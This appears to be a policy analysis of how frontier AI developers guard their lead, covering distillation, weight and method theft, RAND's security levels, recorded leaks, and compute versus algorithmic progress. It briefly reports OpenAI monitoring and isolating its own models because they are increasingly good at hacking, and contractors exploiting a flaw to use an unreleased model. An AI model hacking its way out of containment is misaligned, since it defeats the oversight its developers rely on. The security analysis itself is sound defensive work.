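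Anthropic has also turned distillers away, giving up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Distillers pay for access, so a company earns more in the short run if it doesn't block them.

Hiding traces also deprives users of a record of what a model did. This matters most for agents, which may work for hours and can delete files or send messages. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to find out what went wrong. A trace is not always reliable, but O'Shei argues that it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. OpenAI can still read the full traces, but customers investigating a failure must rely on summaries that OpenAI controls.

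### Whether the law reaches distillation

Contract law applies most directly. Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April that all three American companies considered the campaigns a breach of their terms of service (Toner, 2026). But a laboratory that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to those terms, and an American company would struggle to collect damages from a firm in China that opened its accounts under false names.

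Copyright is poorly suited to protecting a model's outputs. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself probably has no protection. Suing would also be awkward for AI developers, because they have argued in court that they may train on other people's copyrighted books and articles without permission.

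Trade secret law is more likely to protect a model's hidden reasoning than its ordinary answers. A company cannot easily call an answer secret after sending it to a customer, and the law allows people to study a product they have obtained honestly. Reasoning that a company encrypts and guards looks much more like a secret, and the federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire one, which might cover fake identities. Even ordinary answers might get some protection under *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could amount to taking a trade secret, although anyone could look up a single quote for free. Courts have not settled how far that ruling extends to an AI model's answers. Laws against fraud and the use of stolen payment cards apply in any case, but they punish the way a distiller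 got access and not the training that followed.

Current export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but do not cover distillation. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told Fortune (2026). The Trump administration called unauthorised distillation "unacceptable" in an April memo, and Wolf thought new controls were possible. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models. Sanctions would not require a company to prove its losses in court, but the government would still have to decide which organisation was behind a network of false accounts.

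## Whether weights and code can be protected from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights, unlike a distiller, does not depend on an account that the developer can close and does not have to pay for training. The developer has already paid for that, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concluded that besides the weights, a thief would need only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its design, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time.

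But the weights are little help in building the next model, because they don't show what data the developer used, which experiments failed or what settings would suit a larger version. Stolen code and research notes could spare a rival some expensive experiments, though they wouldn't give it a working model. A laboratory with its own chips and engineers might therefore prefer the notes, while a government that wanted a capable hacking tool immediately would want the weights.

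American companies probably have little use for each other's weights. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk prosecution, and any employee who knew about the theft could expose it. States and criminals have less to fear from American courts, so weight theft is more likely to affect which country leads than which American company does.

### Large files and small secrets

Weights are hard to move because they are large. Anthropic says its own take up multiple terabytes. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Customers need far less data, since a 1,000-word answer takes up about six kilobytes and two terabytes would hold more than 300 million of them.

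Anthropic uses limits of this kind. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called them extremely useful, while others said they don't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

Weights are also hard to isolate. The safest place for them is a computer with no network connection, but customers couldn't use a model kept there. A popular model has to run on many servers, some of which may belong to other companies. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Researchers need access too. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

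Methods are much harder to guard than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A page of notes is too small for a limit on outgoing traffic to stop. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge up so that few people or computers hold a complete method. To guard against the most capable states, a company might also have to move research into isolated facilities and restrict remote work and travel.

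### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It divided attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
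|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence |
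| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; processors that keep weights encrypted while using them; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

At SL4, a company cannot rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

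The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to give no more than a few dozen people access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

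### Where developers stand in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives an unusually detailed account of the company's weight security. Anthropic says it protects its most capable models against most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop states that target it with new methods of attack, or about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. SL3 should stop these insiders too, so Anthropic's stated protection falls short of SL3 in at least one respect.

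Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, it widened the exclusion and first applied the standard to a model it was releasing, Claude Opus 4, as described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

In August 2026 Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, according to a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's second risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic listed ten controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, but blacked out its caveats on six of them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the controls work.

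Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding data centres run by providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. Anthropic's success against distillation may also increase the risk of theft, because anyone who can no longer copy a model by training on its answers has more reason to steal the weights.

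Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate AI research or replace scarce experts in making new biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone. An earlier version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that if safety requires SL4 across the industry, anything less from Anthropic is presumably not enough.

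Other companies are harder to place on RAND's scale. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 developers with published safety policies. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy used RAND's levels to recommend how much security future models need, but that doesn't show how well the company guards its current ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework linking its security practices to Californian and European law. In August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new measures, including stronger isolation for research computers and fewer permanent access rights, but didn't give a RAND level.

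### Losses on record

Meta lost control of its LLaMA weights in March 2023, about a week after it announced the model. It had been giving copies to researchers who applied, and somebody posted the files on a public forum. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on their laptops. Meta could not get the weights back, and in July it released the next model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

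In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, which an employee of an early-access customer had leaked. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into its systems.

Hackers have had more success with code and documents. Around 2010, hackers broke into Google and gained the ability to alter its source code, and in 2022 the group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Insiders have also taken material, such as the Google chip documents in the Linwei Ding case. xAI claims that a departing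 engineer took its code base in 2025, but no court has ruled on that claim after a full trial.

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 were less serious than the theft of a model. In March the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a software update. Competitors could see how the tool directs the model, but the code included neither weights nor training methods. In April Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, but they did not get its weights. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, but by then the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The company learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its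 bioweapon filters off*.

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. When American officials accused Moonshot of stealing an Anthropic model in July, they meant distillation. But a successful theft by a state would probably stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intruders this sophisticated usually stay hidden for years.

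### What strong security costs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that weak security would hand America's lead in AI to China. He worried first about the theft of methods, because he thought laboratories were already working out the ideas behind far more capable systems. He expected theft of the weights to become decisive later, once a model could do AI research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a foreign adversary with stolen weights could wipe out "potentially years of technological advantage".

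Aschenbrenner acknowledged that security would slow research but thought it was worth the delay. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and security slows its research by 10 percent. The company would lose a little more than a month of progress over a year, while a rival that stole everything would erase the whole lead. If theft were otherwise certain, security would be worth having even if it had only a one-in-seven chance of preventing it.

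The trade-off is different if the closest competitor is another American company that isn't stealing anything, because the company that adopts strong security then falls a month further behind, or loses a month of its lead, unless its competitor accepts the same delay. Aschenbrenner recognised this problem, and Anthropic's reason for not committing to SL4 alone is much the same. A company that adopts SL3 may also still lose its weights to a state that only SL5 would stop.

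The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but OpenAI has given some evidence of the real costs. After a security incident involving Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it tightened the controls on its research computers, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and some other work was still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI took these steps mainly to contain its own models, which are increasingly good at hacking, so a company worried only about thieves would not face all of these costs. But isolating computers and limiting access rights help against both thieves and models that hack.

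Anthropic has built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security to measure how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026 it doubted isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, though it had put little of its effort into the physical security those environments would need.

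Governments could pay some of these costs. Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the American think tank IFP, calls for the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year national effort covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. No single company would then have to develop all the technology itself, but researchers would still have to work under the restrictions.

### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

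Sceptics reply that stolen weights go out of date within months. Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between May 2025 and February 2026, so a thief who took the first would soon have been three versions behind. A theft also can't save a rival more time than it would have needed to catch up by itself, so it could plausibly save several years only for a rival that was already several years behind. Stealing o1, for example, would have saved DeepSeek only about four months on contest mathematics.

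This reply is weaker if the intruder stays inside the company and can copy each new model. A thief can also use a stolen model to generate training data that includes full reasoning traces, without risking a ban. That data stays useful after the model is out of date.

The reply would be weakest for a model that could do most AI research by itself, because a thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to develop its successor. Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly reach that point as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its current security goals by then, but the broadest one, a major strengthening of its internal systems, has a target date of July 2027.

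## How much of a lead is private knowledge and how much is computing power

Papers, new recruits, distillation and theft all spread knowledge between developers, but they do not give a rival more computing power. If a firm leads because it has more compute, even perfect secrecy adds little to its lead and leaks do little damage, because a rival that learns everything still lacks the hardware. If the lead comes from methods and data instead, a bad leak could end it.

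A better method gives a firm a lead only while its rivals lack it. The transformer, for example, improved every developer's models and did not keep Google ahead. Assessing containment therefore requires knowing how much of AI's progress comes from methods that one firm has and its rivals lack, not just how much comes from better methods overall.

### What 809 models suggest

Three researchers at MIT have tried to measure this directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, corrected for lucky guesses. They counted a model's training compute as six operations for each weight and each token of training text, and then fitted this equation:

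log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. This scale suits a test because no model can score above 100 percent, so the same improvement adds fewer points near the top. The release-period term captures progress that reached the whole field. The developer term captures a firm's lasting advantages, such as better data or engineering, and the remainder is specific to one model.

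A model that scores 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises the odds to about 2.2 to 1 and the score to 69 percent. Shared progress between the study's first period (up to September 2023) and its last (from July 2024) raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the compute would. The base-10 logarithm of 7.5 is about 0.875, and 0.79 times that is 0.69, so this progress adds 0.69 to the log-odds and raises the score from 50 to 67 percent.

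| Change to a model that scores 50% | Added to the log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute | 0.24 | 56% |
| Shared progress, worth 7.5 times the compute | 0.69 | 67% |
| Ten times the compute | 0.79 | 69% |
| The largest developer advantage, worth 61 times the compute | 1.41 | 80% |
| 5,000 times the compute | 2.92 | 95% |

Mertens and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the study's last period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the first. In their equation, compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. They summarise this as 80 to 90 percent at the frontier, and conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

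Compute explains much less of the variation across all 809 models, only 32 percent. The developer explains about 14 percent, and 47 percent falls into the remainder. Most of the 809 are small models that hobbyists and companies have adapted in different ways, so they differ in more than size.

### Know-how counts for more in small models

The 61-fold figure compares small developers with the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which was building the most capable models at the time. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, after allowing for release dates.

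These numbers probably overstate how much small models owe to private knowledge. When a company distils a small model from a larger teacher model, the formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so some of what looks like private knowledge is the effect of that compute.

The study's estimates of efficiency for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ by less than a factor of two. The margins of error are far too wide to rank the three firms, because the study includes few closed models and relies on outside guesses about their compute. The estimates show no sign of a large, permanent secret at any of the three, but they can't rule one out.

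The study is also poorly suited to detecting temporary secrets, because its developer term stays fixed for the whole period. If a firm finds a method, keeps it secret for six months and then loses it to rivals, the benefit will appear partly in the remainder and partly in shared progress. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes such innovations. Much of what containment protects therefore falls within the 47 percent that the study does not explain.

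### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 without a regression. It asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. A technique can close the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because doubling everyone's efficiency would leave the gap at tenfold.

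Scarcity does give poorer developers a reason to look for savings. They can also take more risks, because a bold idea that fails costs them less than it would cost a company whose training runs are many times larger. But richer companies can test more ideas, and at the scale where they will use them. They also pay better, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer, the laws describing how models improve with size, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

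Copying helps leaders as well as followers, because OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers too. Distillation favours the follower, but Epoch AI guesses that the savings are less than tenfold. Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It calls its evidence "pretty limited", however, and says another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that conclusion.

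The case for computing power is strongest when the gap in compute is as wide as tenfold. When two companies have similar data centres, a modest secret can decide which one leads. In the MIT equation, doubling compute raises a score from 50 to 56 percent, and a rival with a private method that doubles its efficiency would match that gain exactly. Compute may determine which companies are in the leading group, while private knowledge determines their order within it.

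### Evidence that methods have mattered more

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a very different account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

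Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this. But the statement about compute is specific, and McCandlish said publishing it put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

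Kaplan also published a record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Some models with similar losses had very different abilities. According to 许, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

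GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137. The MIT study treats GPT-4.5 as the top model of its period, but within weeks OpenAI had a more capable model because of a later stage of training, reinforcement learning. That stage also takes compute, so the gain came from both compute and knowing a productive new way to use it.

### How fast methods improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from public data. They combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and assumed that

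capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the reward for extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a recipe and differ in how much compute they took, so the differences in capability show what compute alone is worth. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so each year developers needed only about a sixth as much compute to train a model of a given capability.

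The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

By the central estimates, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year on this scale, and better methods account for slightly more than half of that. A rival with the leader's methods but a tenth of its compute would be 0.39 behind, or about eight months of progress. A rival with equal compute but methods a year out of date would be 0.30 behind, or about six and a half months. The two gaps are similar, but few well-equipped rivals stay that far behind on methods. If they catch up on methods in four months, the leader's secrets give it a lead of about two months.

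Some estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher because they measure something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, counting only the models that reached each level with the least compute. This measure is better for a follower who wants to match last year's abilities with as little compute as possible, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone could overtake the current leader through better methods alone.

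### Why the estimates disagree

The MIT study and Ho and colleagues give similar estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress. The MIT study's 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 20 months between the middles of its two periods is about 3.5-fold a year, well within the range that Ho and colleagues give. They disagree mostly about how much compute grew. The figures from Ho and colleagues imply growth of about 4.5-fold a year at the frontier, while compute in the MIT comparison grows 5,000-fold in 19 months.

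One reason is that the comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and ends with one of the largest closed models. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the study's data for the first period, but OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 four months before it. If compute had instead grown 4.5-fold a year for 20 months, or about 12-fold in all, it would account for about 0.9 of log-odds under the MIT equation and shared progress for 0.7, which is much nearer to an even split.

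The other reason is that the comparison ends with GPT-4.5, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute that model took. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate for it, as they did for 15 other models. These 16 estimates are too few to change the value of compute in the equation much, but the frontier result compares just two models, including GPT-4.5. They therefore repeated the analysis without the 16 models, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best model. The table shows how much each term contributed to the change in log-odds.

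| Source of the change | From Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | From Llama 2 70B (30%) to DeepSeek V3 (73%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

The −1.3 in the GPT-4.5 column means the model did much worse than its estimated compute would predict. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. That may be true, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same result. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution from compute would drop to 2.1 and most of the apparent inefficiency would disappear.

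The study's compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also looks too high. At 10^25.8 operations, it is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The likely cause is that the study's formula counts every weight for every token, but V3, like R1, uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. With Epoch AI's figure, the contribution from compute would fall from 1.5 to about 0.6, slightly less than the contribution from shared progress. The 0.6 is only a rough guide, because a proper correction would mean fitting the whole equation again. The same error would also make DeepSeek's methods look less efficient than they are, and the study ranks DeepSeek as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

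Estimates for Claude have had similar problems. In a thread about Anthropic's announcement, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that the first training run for the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the announcement, Nesov lowered the estimate of the Nvidia chips needed for the run from 50,000 to 25,000. Nesov also noted that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

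Kaplan's figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute explains nearly everything. The MIT study's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and in 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that took less than a fortieth of that. Either the estimate for GPT-4.5 was far too high, or methods had improved so much that most of that compute was no longer needed. In either case, methods would matter more than the study suggests.

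The two accounts also cover different years. The MIT data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody had published how much compute they use while answering. But Ho and colleagues found that all the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest factor. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shared progress had the same effect as using 11 times the compute, and the developer also mattered more.

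### Methods that pay off only with compute

Splitting the credit between compute and methods assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that this is often untrue. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Published results suggest that the innovations they did not test added less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

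Much of the missing gain came from methods that help more as models grow, above all the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, shows how such methods can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times as large in 2025 as it was in 2018, only because models are bigger. The usual calculation would then show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had improved an algorithm after 2018. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concludes that some apparent algorithmic progress may come from scaling up compute.

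This probably distorts a company's own measurements less than it distorts the historical record. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it instead tested the new methods with 10²⁵ operations, they might match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. Comparing methods only a year apart, with a threefold difference in compute, therefore exaggerates the gain, but the new methods are still better at the smaller scale. Kaplan's claim about recent years is less exposed to this problem than claims about the whole decade.

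The finding also means that the value of a leak depends on who receives it. A method that saves little on small models but a great deal on the largest is most valuable to another company with enormous data centres. If such a method leaked from Anthropic, OpenAI would gain more from it than a university would.

### The compute behind a secret

Most of the studies count only the compute used to train each finished model, not the larger share used for experiments. A model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train may depend on methods that took far more to discover. So even if training runs were smaller than outsiders thought, as Kaplan said, a company may still have needed more than a small data centre to find Anthropic's methods.

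Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company with the leader's staff but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's pace. That figure depends on exponents that are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main argument does not depend on them. If they are roughly right, a firm with little compute falls behind both because it trains smaller models and because it discovers fewer ways to improve them.

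Finding a secret method takes compute, and a rival that learns the method from a leak doesn't have to repeat that work. A leak can therefore do the leader serious harm even in an industry that runs on compute. The rival benefits only until the leader's larger research programme finds something better.

Some private knowledge, such as how to get better training data, depends less on experiments. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that many of the gains people credit to algorithms come from better training data, much of it proprietary. It cites two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, with revenues of around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories. The February essay on algorithmic progress gives a rough example. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019. The essay's guess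 is that this 600-fold saving combines 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. Companies also disclose least about their data, so a private advantage may last longest there. But a supplier that sells to several laboratories spreads part of that advantage among them.

Private methods would become more valuable if companies agreed to limit how capable their models may become, because researchers would keep finding improvements that nobody was allowed to use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that leaks or theft of this unused progress could speed up other developers. A thief would get several steps of improvement at once.

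### What data would settle the question

Companies have begun to publish more, but not yet what outsiders need. OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February as it had from 2022 to 2025. A loss curve alone cannot show whether larger training runs or better methods caused the faster fall. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies are improving but cannot tell which is ahead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

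The most useful new data would be the true training compute of each frontier model, with reinforcement learning counted separately, to replace the guesses in the MIT study. Companies could also report what they spend on experiments, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute. Davidson suggests that a company could separate the effect of methods from the effect of scale by training small models with this year's recipe and last year's, using the same compute for both.

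None of this would separate private progress from shared progress. Doing so would require training models with two companies' recipes on equal compute and comparing the results on the same tests. No company would hand its recipe to a competitor, but an independent auditor could run the trials inside each company and publish only the ratio of the results. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's recipes came out nearly equal, neither company would lose much if the other learned its recipe. A threefold difference would outweigh most compute advantages between them.

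Auditors already get some of the access this would take, but not permission to report what they see. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that its competitors don't know and could use.

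## How long a lead lasts

Outsiders can't inspect a company's methods, but they can see when each company reaches a given level of ability. They choose a test and a score, then measure the lag, which is the time from when the first closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) reaches that score until a rival's model does.

OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several scores that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek-R1 passed some of them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months. In 2026 independent researchers measured about 110 such lags on 17 benchmarks (standard tests), usually at scores five percentage points apart.

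The lead that o1-preview opened in September 2024 lasted 4.3 months, until R1 matched it in January 2025. The same figure measures how far behind the best open-weight model was at that point. We can measure how far behind the best open-weight model is today, but not how long the current lead will last, because no rival has yet matched the best closed model. Averaging only the recent leads that have ended would leave out those still running, which would make leads seem to be getting shorter even if they weren't.

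Looking back avoids that problem but misses any progress the leader has made since. If a company doubled its model's abilities tomorrow, the best open-weight model would still match the same old closed model, so its measured lag would not change.

The backward lag also grows by a day every day until a rival releases a better model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher and writer Raschka (2026) found that the first closed model to reach the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed.

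### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most published estimates come from Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 about 158. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds separate tests of hacking and visual reasoning. Raschka used a general index from another testing company, Artificial Analysis.

Two government bodies also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

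| Follower | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
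| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General benchmarks | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days | Raschka |
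| Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | General index | 177 days | Raschka |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from how a tie is defined. Scores on Epoch AI's index can have error ranges about ten points wide. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI resampled its data many times and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the average lead would have been six months instead of four.

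The comparison between countries is stricter, because a Chinese model has to score within one point of the American one. When Epoch AI made that estimate, using models released up to December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 also lowers the average lag for open-weight models, but not for Chinese ones, because it matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

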